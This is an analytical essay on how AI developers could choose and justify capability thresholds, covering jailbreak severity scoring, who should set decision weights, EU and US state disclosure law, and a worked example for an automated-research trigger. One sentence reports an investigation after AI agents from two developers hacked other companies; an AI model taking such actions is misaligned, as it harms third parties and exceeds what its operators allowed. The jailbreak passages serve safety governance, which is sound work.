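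Security experts have responded by developing other tools. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree that leads to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws lessons for AI from this history.

### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards. Outside researchers often find jailbreaks and report them to the developer, who decides how serious they are. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. Drawing on that experience, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

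In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating for AI jailbreaks. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) that the rating resembles CVSS and grades a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The Forum had already acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult to set and evaluate.

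The criteria are similar to those in a draft that Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had published in early July. Anthropic's version also includes how easily an attacker could discover the technique. It adds the scores on its four criteria and places the total in one of five bands, from informational to critical.

Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. On such a scale, adding scores is like multiplying the factors behind them, just as adding exponents multiplies powers of ten. Adding scores therefore suits a danger that depends on several factors together, which partly answers the objection about water and arsenic. The draft goes further for one criterion by stopping the scoring if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. The jailbreak then goes in the lowest band, however easy it is to use.

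A sum can still understate the severity of a jailbreak that is narrow and hard to use but reveals something extremely dangerous. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise the final rating but never lower it. Under this rule, a company can't make a serious finding look minor by lowering its final rating, but it could still give low scores on the separate criteria. An outside assessor would need to see those scores and the evidence for them.

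The draft measures the attacker's gain against whatever tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same behaviour today would add nothing because every scanner can find the flaw. Comparing against current tools is sensible for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it brings back the problem of moving baselines, because a rating can fall when competitors release more dangerous models.

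These ratings apply to weaknesses in a model's safeguards, not to the model's capabilities. A company could still use them in a safety policy, such as by promising to restrict access to a model within a day if someone reports a critical jailbreak. Experience with CVSS suggests the company should also track which jailbreaks attackers are using, since severity scores alone did little to predict which software vulnerabilities attackers would exploit.

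### What carries over to capability thresholds

The radioactive waste committee is the closest match for a company choosing a threshold, because it compared courses of action. It also had specialists do the scoring and people with a broader mandate set the weights, which an AI company could copy directly. But the committee had almost three years, and a company may release several models in that time.

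The drug panels' agreement is less likely to carry over to AI. Those panels could consult decades of hospital and crime records, and the top three drugs were far ahead of the rest. Candidate AI thresholds are likely to be much closer together, with less evidence to separate them. Two AI panels might well agree that help with making a pathogen is more dangerous than help with finding published papers, but disagree about which level of help should trigger safeguards.

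Some pathogens and software flaws fell near a boundary wherever the experts put it, and some AI models will too. A company can decide beforehand what to do with a model whose test results fall within the margin of error around a threshold. It might apply the stronger safeguards until further testing shows that the model is below the threshold.

After an agency turned the panel's scores for nicotine products into a single percentage, most people saw that figure without the paper's caveats. A company that publishes a threshold should therefore include the range of the experts' estimates and a date by which it will review them. It should also avoid using a weighted total to claim that one model is some percentage safer than another.

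## Whose values should the weights express, and who can hold the company to them?

An AI company that leaves the scoring to specialists, as Britain's radioactive waste committee did, still has to decide who sets the weights. The candidates are its own leaders, outside experts, regulators, and the people who would suffer if the threshold were too lax.

### Who could supply the weights

Company leaders know what safeguards cost, and their staff are more likely to enforce a threshold that management chose. But the outsiders who would suffer most of the harm have no say in how the company is run.

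Outside experts have less at stake, but knowing how a virus spreads doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much research to give up to stop it. Their values may also differ from other people's. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that experts' ratings of a technology's risk closely followed estimates of yearly deaths, while the public also cared whether a hazard was catastrophic, uncontrollable or imposed on them without consent. A panel of experts might give these concerns no weight. It is also difficult to keep experts independent. Three of the people who wrote or advised on Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives developers' safety reports, respectively.

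Regulators have more legitimacy, since voters can remove the politicians who oversee them. But a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento would also be choosing for people in other countries, who can't vote there. Officials may also expect more blame for a disaster than for research that never happened, and so give more weight to preventing disasters. So far they have mostly avoided the question. Under the EU's code of practice, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

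A pandemic would expose nearly everyone, including patients who would benefit from the research that a strict threshold delays. They won't all agree, so a company would need a random sample of the public and time to explain the problem to them. Some may want extra protection for those least able to protect themselves. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A weighted sum counts every death equally, so a panel that wanted similar protection would have to add a criterion or a floor.

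There is little public deliberation to build on. The OECD has held a public consultation on AI thresholds, but respondents to consultations are self-selected, and most have a professional interest. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, but the exercise covered how a model should behave, not how much risk to accept. No one appears to have asked a representative group of citizens what chance of an AI catastrophe they would tolerate. There is a precedent for consulting the public about a hazardous technology, as US nuclear regulators did on their safety goals in the early 1980s.

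The case for a regulator is strongest in setting the floor, because a limit on catastrophic risk should not depend on which company built the model. Above the floor, a random sample of the public has the best claim to set the weights. Company leaders could publish their own weights alongside the public's, so that readers can see whether the two sets lead to different thresholds.

### Combining the weights of different people

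If the company asks all four groups and they disagree, even a simple average of their weights includes a decision about how much each group counts. In the worked example, suppose the leaders give harm avoided a weight of .35, the experts .55, the regulators .60 and the public .80, and each group divides the rest among the other criteria in the original proportions. The simple average is .575, and the middle threshold beats the early one, 70 to 63.9. If the public counts for half and the other three groups share the other half equally, the average rises to .65 and the early threshold wins, 70.25 to 70.

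Voting doesn't avoid the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four modest conditions at once. The method must produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No one person's preferences may always determine the group's ranking. Majority voting fails the first condition because most people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

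The worked example happens to avoid this problem. As long as people accept the same scores, no set of weights can put the middle threshold last, so people disagree only about whether to move earlier or later from the middle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people always gives a consistent ranking in such cases. With a longer list of thresholds, or a dispute about the scores, majority voting could go in circles again.

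Averaging weights avoids Arrow's result by using how strongly people care as well as how they rank the options. This requires comparing strength of feeling between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that numerical preferences don't solve Arrow's problem without such comparisons. The comparison is implicit in averaging because everyone's weights add up to 1, so a person who could lose their life counts as much as one who could lose a product feature.

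Ralph Keeney, who helped to develop MCDA in the 1970s, gave averaging a firmer basis in a 2013 paper on group decisions. Each member first completes their own analysis, using their own estimates and values. Under a set of consistency conditions, the group should then rank the options by a weighted sum of the members' results. The conditions don't determine those weights, so the group still has to make a value judgement about how much each member's result should count.

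Keeney's order of work also keeps a group from adopting an option that all its members reject. For example, two people might compare the early and middle thresholds on harm and legitimate use, with weights that sum to 1 and 100 points of harm standing for 1,000 deaths. Both agree that the middle threshold is 50 points better on legitimate use. The first gives harm a weight of .8 but thinks the early threshold would prevent only 100 more deaths, or 10 points. The second gives harm a weight of .2 and thinks the early threshold would prevent 1,000 more, or 100 points. Both prefer the middle threshold, the first by 2 points and the second by 20. If an analyst averages their weights and their estimates separately, harm has a weight of .5 and a difference of 55 points, and the early threshold wins by 2.5 points.

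A company can avoid this by settling on one set of expert estimates before anyone applies weights. Averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging everyone's totals, and an option that everyone prefers always wins.

Even then, an average can hide disagreement. Suppose a safety team gives harm a weight of .80 and prefers the early threshold to the middle one by 83 to 70. A product team gives harm .10, legitimate use .70, reliable measurement .05 and low cost .15, and prefers the late threshold to the middle one by 85 to 61.5. Under their average weights, the middle threshold scores highest, with 65.75 points, although neither team ranks it first. It may be a fair compromise, but a reader who saw only the average would think both teams wanted it.

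The alternative is to report each group's result separately. Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer did this around 2000 with people on opposing sides of the British dispute over genetically modified crops. Each participant chose criteria, gave optimistic and pessimistic scores, and set weights, and the researchers published each person's rankings separately. For a capability threshold, separate results would show which groups would accept the company's choice. Somebody must still make the final decision, but they would have to say openly whom they had overruled.

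### What the law requires companies to disclose

In late 2026, three sets of rules cover how developers explain their thresholds. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

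| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Define measurable levels and justify their use | Describe the approach to defining them | Describe it "in detail" |
| Acceptable risk | State and justify the criteria | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Who sees the policy | The EU's AI Office in full; the public sometimes gets a summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
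| Largest main fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online, comes closest to requiring the reasoning that MCDA would record. Companies must define capability levels for each major danger, including at least one the model has not reached. They must "describe and justify" how they decide whether the risk is acceptable, and explain why using those levels keeps it acceptable. A company may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report that gives detailed reasons for that judgment and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no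 longer hold.

A completed MCDA model could form part of the justification. The code doesn't require companies to consult the public about acceptable risk. They must say whether outsiders influence their decisions and by what process, but it appears they can answer "no". The code lists surveys and community consultations among the optional ways to gather information about a risk.

California requires less explanation but more public disclosure. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a policy that covers how it defines and assesses its thresholds. A company could probably comply by describing the committee that proposes them, without explaining why it draws the line at novices instead of trained biologists. But if it makes an important change, it must publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*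 had found that some companies weakened commitments without clear reasons, and this rule makes that harder.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's wording. Its most relevant addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including further publication requirements. That office could, without a new law, ask every large developer to publish its criteria and weights.

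The EU therefore requires companies to give reasons but lets them keep most of those reasons from the public. The two states require publication, but of few reasons. A company could follow all three sets of rules and still leave the public unable to find out why it set a threshold where it did.

### What outsiders can enforce

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over the most capable models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines. Under the limit described by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

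The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. That investigation concerns what the models did, and there appears to be no public ruling yet on whether a company's reasons for a threshold were good enough.

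In California and New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own policy or makes a misleading statement about it, but neither law lets the state penalise a company for setting its threshold too high. This could discourage precise commitments. A company that published a floor, a set of weights and a rule for combining them would give the attorney general something definite to enforce, while it would be much harder to show that a competitor had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a policy under California's SB 53.

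Members of the public can't sue to enforce New York's or California's disclosure rules. New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. In the EU, individuals can submit complaints, and whistleblowers and businesses that build on another company's model have separate channels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the authorities decide whether to act on a complaint.

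Employees may be the most useful source for outsiders, because they would know if executives had revisited the weights after seeing the result. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a violation to the attorney general, and lets courts award them legal fees if they sue successfully. New York's act has no similar protection.

Neither state requires an independent audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers also dropped them from the RAISE Act. Singer and colleagues support California's approach of trusting companies to design their own practices while government checks the results, but say the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate. Without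 that capacity, officials could confirm that a company had published its weights but not that the scores matched the evidence.

### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Disclosure rules might also improve thresholds by changing how people think when setting them. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates tested a version of this idea in two experiments published in 1996. They told some participants to expect to justify how they made their judgements, and others that only the accuracy of the results would count. Those who expected to explain their procedure used more of the available information and tended to make better-calibrated judgements. Accountability for results alone brought no such benefit and sometimes made judgements worse.

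Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and found that accountability helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached their judgement, and entitled to ask. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to shift their views towards it. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments to defend their decision.

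Current disclosure rules meet only some of these conditions. The AI Office is a legitimate audience with expert advisers, and the code concerns procedure as well as results. But a company can choose its threshold first and write the justification later, and California's 30-day rule explicitly allows this. The panel's most immediate audience may also be a chief executive whose views everyone knows. Telling panel members at the start that an independent reviewer will question them about their reasoning would come closer to what worked in the experiments.

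Accountability can make some errors worse. In a 1989 experiment on consumer choice, Itamar Simonson added a product clearly inferior to one of the existing options. This made the better of the two similar products more popular, especially among people who expected to justify their choice, presumably because it was easy to defend. Adding a threshold slightly worse than the company's favourite could likewise draw a panel towards the favourite. Most of this research involved students and short tasks. It is also more informative about factual estimates than about weights, because researchers can't measure how accurate a weight is.

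### False precision and published weights

The most serious objection to using MCDA here is political. People will argue if an executive announces that preserving research is worth 500 additional deaths, but if the executive announces the same judgement as a score of 70 for the middle threshold and 57.5 for the early one, it sounds like a measurement and only specialists feel able to object. An AI company under suspicion has a motive to present its judgements this way. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often turn to quantification when others distrust them, because following a calculation seems fairer than using discretion.

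A company can also choose a threshold first and then build a model to support it. One person can change which option wins by changing the list of criteria, as the earlier example of splitting legitimate use into five parts showed. A company has more ways to do this, since it also chooses the panel, the options, the scales and the rule for combining people's weights. It could try twenty reasonable versions of the model and publish the one that supports the threshold it wanted. Every number in that version might be defensible, and the document would look more rigorous than a frank statement that executives had used their judgement.

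The reply is that executives who rely on judgement also weigh deaths against research, but nobody else can see how. Once the weights are public, a critic can argue that .50 is too low for harm, recalculate the totals and show that the early threshold scores highest if that weight is above .647. The company then has to defend a particular number. If the company doesn't explain its threshold, a critic can only say that it seems wrong, and the company can answer that it considered everything.

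This reply is convincing only if outsiders can repeat the calculation. In the worked example, they would need the four weights and the twelve scores. They would also need to know how far apart the experts' estimates were and what each scale covers, so that they can translate 100 points into deaths. To detect tuning, they need the rejected options and criteria, any floor, each group's results, and a dated list of changes showing which ones came after someone had calculated the totals. The EU code already requires companies to keep track of key decisions and give that information to the AI Office on request, so a regulator could ask for discarded versions.

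Companies have reason to resist publishing their weights, because people dislike open trade-offs between lives and money. In a 2000 study by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to impose heavier punitive damages on a company that had compared the cost of a safety measure with the lives it would save. A company that published its weights could therefore look worse in court than one that made the same trade-off without writing it down. Requiring every large developer to publish its weights would at least remove the advantage of staying silent.

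Security justifies withholding some of the evidence behind the scores, such as which safeguards an attacker could get around or where a model gives the most help in making a pathogen. An independent reviewer could check that evidence and confirm in public that the scores follow from it. Security doesn't justify withholding the weights, because learning that a panel values research half as much as preventing 1,000 deaths doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

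Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information. Both state laws let companies redact trade secrets, but require them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. A company might reasonably hide the exact cost of its safeguards while publishing the score on the low-cost criterion. Redacting the criteria or the weights would defeat the main reason to publish the model, which is to let outsiders contest the company's value judgements.

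## How would a company run this process for one real threshold?

Automated AI research is a good test case because Anthropic has changed its threshold for it three times in 2026, and METR still found the July result open to dispute. No company has tried the process described here. This example uses invented scores and weights to show how a developer might choose such a threshold. The process would be most useful to a company that hasn't reached its threshold yet, though Anthropic could use it to choose its next one.

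### Four candidate triggers

The company first writes down what the threshold is for. Suppose it wants certain safeguards working before AI models can replace its research staff. These are the safeguards Anthropic plans: full logging of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests. All four candidate thresholds trigger the same safeguards, so they differ only in when they trigger them.

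| Candidate | Trigger | Anthropic's position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Progress at 1.5 times the baseline pace | Probably crossed by September |
| Expected doubling | A forecast that the pace will double within six months | Announced as met, but with no time limit |
| Measured doubling | An index of model abilities rising at twice the baseline pace | Too close to call |
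| Substitution | Models able to replace the research staff at a competitive cost | Not close |

Anthropic concedes in its policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter safeguards. Anthropic would probably have crossed this threshold by September, when the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

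The third candidate's result depends on how analysts measure it, even though it sounds the most objective. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger set at 2 would have fired if it used the top of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks. The company therefore has to decide which index, models, baseline period and part of the interval to use before anyone sees the next result.

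None of the first three triggers requires proof that AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it but called that figure very uncertain. Other causes are common enough to matter. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new type of model. It is simpler to let a trigger fire whatever the cause and have experts estimate how often it would be a false alarm.

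### Separating the estimates from the values

Three criteria are enough. The first is readiness, the chance that the safeguards will be working in time. The second is low burden, measured by how many months the company would run the safeguards before it needed them. The third is how easily outsiders can check whether the trigger has fired. Legitimate use, which mattered for the biological weapons threshold, hardly varies here because logging and security research don't block customers' requests.

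Readiness is a proxy for harm avoided, and improving it may not reduce harm. But nobody can credibly estimate how many deaths automated AI research would cause, so the people who set the weights would instead need a clear description of what could happen if the safeguards came late.

| Question | Type | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long do the safeguards take to install? | Fact | Estimates panel |
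| How long before models could replace the staff would each trigger fire? | Fact | Estimates panel |
| How often would each trigger be a false alarm? | Fact | Estimates panel |
| How large a chance of being late is acceptable? | Value | Regulator or, failing that, the board |
| How much extra burden is a gain in readiness worth? | Value | Weights panel |
| How much does outside checking matter? | Value | Weights panel |

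The estimates panel might have ten members, including outside evaluators, forecasters and security engineers. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. The same rule would keep employees off the panel, though they could brief it.

The panel should agree on a list of evidence with the company before starting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* names three internal sources that Anthropic used in February: tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. A company can withdraw evidence after the process starts, and the panel should publish any such withdrawal. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety partway through METR's later assessment.

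The facilitator must also make sure that everyone is estimating the same thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Cotra cites informal reports from staff that their own work sped up twelvefold. Progress could still be only twice as fast in both cases, but an expert who confused these figures with the pace of progress would think the company had passed the threshold long ago.

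The experts would answer about a dozen questions using the IDEA protocol. One seed question could be what the next model will score on the index. Even well-informed people find this kind of forecast hard. For example, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From the floor to a result

Before the estimates come in, the regulator or board sets a floor. Suppose it requires at least a 90 percent chance that the safeguards will be working before models can replace the research staff. The panel then produces these central estimates:

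| | Early warning | Expected doubling | Measured doubling | Substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being ready | 99% | 95% | 91% | 20% |
| Months of safeguards before they are needed | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The substitution threshold fails because it is triggered only when the models can already do the work. The measured doubling threshold passes by one percentage point, but would fail if the minimum applied to the low end of the experts' range. The board must decide beforehand which figure must meet the minimum.

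The weights panel has twelve randomly chosen members of the public. After two days of briefing, they give swing weights privately. They then meet for a two-day decision conference with a facilitator, several of the experts and the executive who will propose the threshold to the board. The executive can answer questions but gives weights separately. After the discussion, the twelve give their weights privately again. Suppose the averages are those in the table.

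| Criterion | Weight | Early warning | Expected doubling | Measured doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readiness | .50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Low burden | .30 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Outside checking | .20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1.00 | 66 | 43 | 50 |

The early warning scores highest. If the other two weights keep their ratio of 3 to 2, it stays first as long as readiness has a weight above about .40. Below .40, measured doubling comes first. Expected doubling, the kind of trigger Anthropic used in November, scores 0 on outside checking because it depends on private forecasts. With these scores, it could come first only if outside checking had a weight below about .05. A company that preferred expected doubling would have a reason to publish its forecasts so that outsiders could check them.

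The main drawback of the early warning is that the company would apply safeguards a year before it needs them. The conference could add a two-stage option that starts logging at 1.5 times the baseline pace and applies the full set of safeguards once a doubling is measured. The experts would have to estimate how ready the company would be under that option before the group scored it. The company would then publish the whole record, including the first set of weights and the rejected candidates.

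### Tests of stability

Six weeks after the conference, the same twelve people weight the criteria again from the same briefing, without seeing their earlier numbers. Meanwhile, a second panel of ten experts and a second group of twelve members of the public, with their own facilitator, work from the same evidence without knowing the first result.

The company announces before the first meeting what will count as failure. For example, the exercise could fail if the second group's estimates and weights select a different trigger, if the second set of experts puts the chosen trigger below the floor, or if more than three of the original twelve people give new weights that select a different trigger. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but fixing them early stops the company from deciding afterwards that a large disagreement was small.

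Some disagreement between groups is due to chance. Suppose people's weights for readiness have a true average of .50 and a standard deviation of .12. With the first panel's scores, measured doubling ranks first if the average weight falls below .405. A second group of twelve would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of averaging that low, but the chance would be about 10 percent if the true average were .45. If the result is close, the company therefore needs to use larger groups or acknowledge that the public is divided.

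If the two exercises select different triggers, the analyst can find the source of the disagreement by putting the second group's weights, and then its estimates, into the first group's model. Until the company resolves the disagreement, the earlier trigger should apply. Even if both groups select the same trigger, it could be wrong, because any error in the briefing would affect both groups.

### What would reopen the threshold?

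A company needs to be able to change a bad threshold, but it shouldn't be able to change an inconvenient one. It can publish the grounds for reopening along with the threshold, and tie each to an input in the model. For example:

- A new measurement falls outside the experts' published 90 percent range.
- The leading models score above 90 percent on most of the tests in the index, so it can no longer show much improvement.
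- The safeguards take twice as long to install as the experts estimated.
- A serious incident reveals a danger that the panel didn't consider.

The second of these may happen soon. METR has warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. An approaching release, a competitor's new model or a test result just over the threshold would not be grounds for reopening.

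When one of the grounds applies, the analyst changes only the affected input and recalculates the totals. The current trigger stays unless another one now wins, in which case the record shows which piece of evidence changed the threshold. Executives can't revise the weights themselves and must ask a new weights panel to do it. A stricter threshold can take effect immediately, but a looser one should need the agreement of a second panel and apply only to models whose training starts after the change.

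These rules might have changed how Anthropic handled its July revision, which excluded cases where AI was sustaining a steady pace of progress. In its list of changes, the company described this as a better definition of what the threshold was meant to capture, and cited no new measurement. The rules would have required it to show that the new wording matched a purpose it had already written down, or to take the change to a weights panel. If the revision made the threshold harder to reach, the company would also have had to judge the models of July 15 under the old wording.

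Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each former safety goal, along with its target date, status and removal date. One goal, for finding weaknesses in the company's own safeguards, dates from February 19. Anthropic completed it on October 6 and removed it on October 19. The company also says it will try not to weaken these goals merely because it can't achieve them. It could keep the same kind of record for its thresholds and make the same promise about them.

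### People and time

METR's assessment of Anthropic, a real example of the work involved in gathering evidence, took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The other figures below are assumptions, based loosely on the usual length of decision conferences and the experts' workload in SaferAI's ransomware study.

| Task | People | Days each | Person-days |
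| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering evidence | 2.5 | 55 | 138 |
| Two facilitators, an analyst and an organiser | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Two estimates panels | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Two weights panels, including conferences | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Repeating the weights | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Total | | | 460 |

That is about two years of one person's work, which a large AI company could easily afford. Finding the experts may be harder. At SaferAI's acceptance rate of nine in 43, the company would need to invite about 96 people to fill 20 places. A standing pool of experts would save time on later rounds.

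If the evidence and panels were ready, the company would need about eight weeks to produce a provisional threshold. It might spend two weeks on the options, criteria and floor, two on the estimates, two on the briefing and conference, and two on further analysis and publication. The repeat weighting would come in week twelve. If the company had to gather the evidence first, and took as long as METR did, it would need about nineteen weeks to produce the provisional threshold.

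### Does AI change too fast for this?

Anthropic's recent policy revisions seem to support the objection that this process takes too long. The company published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. Even the eight-week process would take longer than any of these intervals.

But a company can revise its policy without any change in the evidence about AI. The second April revision, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. The threshold for automated research changed on February 24, April 2 and July 8, at intervals of 37 and 97 days. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2, 147 days later. An eight-week process would have fitted into the second interval, and the nineteen-week one into the period since July. The April and July changes were also partly attempts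 to make the definition match what the company had meant all along. If the process had started with a statement of the purpose, the company might have noticed some of those problems earlier.

The pace of AI progress is a more serious difficulty. In the policy's example, doubled progress means that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, or doubles about every eight weeks. By the time the company published its threshold, its newest model could have twice the effective compute of the one the experts had studied. A trigger based on the pace of progress should go out of date more slowly than one based on a test score, but the experts' estimates of lead time could still be wrong by the end of the process.

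The company can reduce this risk by applying its strictest plausible candidate threshold until the process finishes. It can also update its estimates and weights on different schedules. People's views on how much burden to accept for readiness probably change more slowly than benchmark results, so convening a panel once a year to set the weights may be enough. The company could update the estimates with each risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Murray and colleagues designed their method so that analysts can reuse the experts' mapping from test scores to risk, which would let the company update some estimates without reconvening the experts.

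For an urgent decision, a two-week version might use six experts for a day, one group of twelve for a one-day conference, and three staff, or about 50 person-days in total. The group would rank the swings instead of giving them exact weights. With readiness first, low burden second and outside checking third, the ranking formula gives weights of .61, .28 and .11. The early warning then scores highest, with 70 points, compared with 47 for expected doubling and 39 for measured doubling.

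The short version omits the second panel and the repeat weighting, so the company couldn't tell whether the result was stable. A small change in the ranking could also change the result. If the group ranked low burden just ahead of readiness, the weight on readiness would fall from .61 to .28 and measured doubling would win by a wide margin, even though people's views had barely changed. A company could reasonably use the short version to tighten a threshold quickly, but not to loosen one. The result should expire after about three months unless the full process confirms it.
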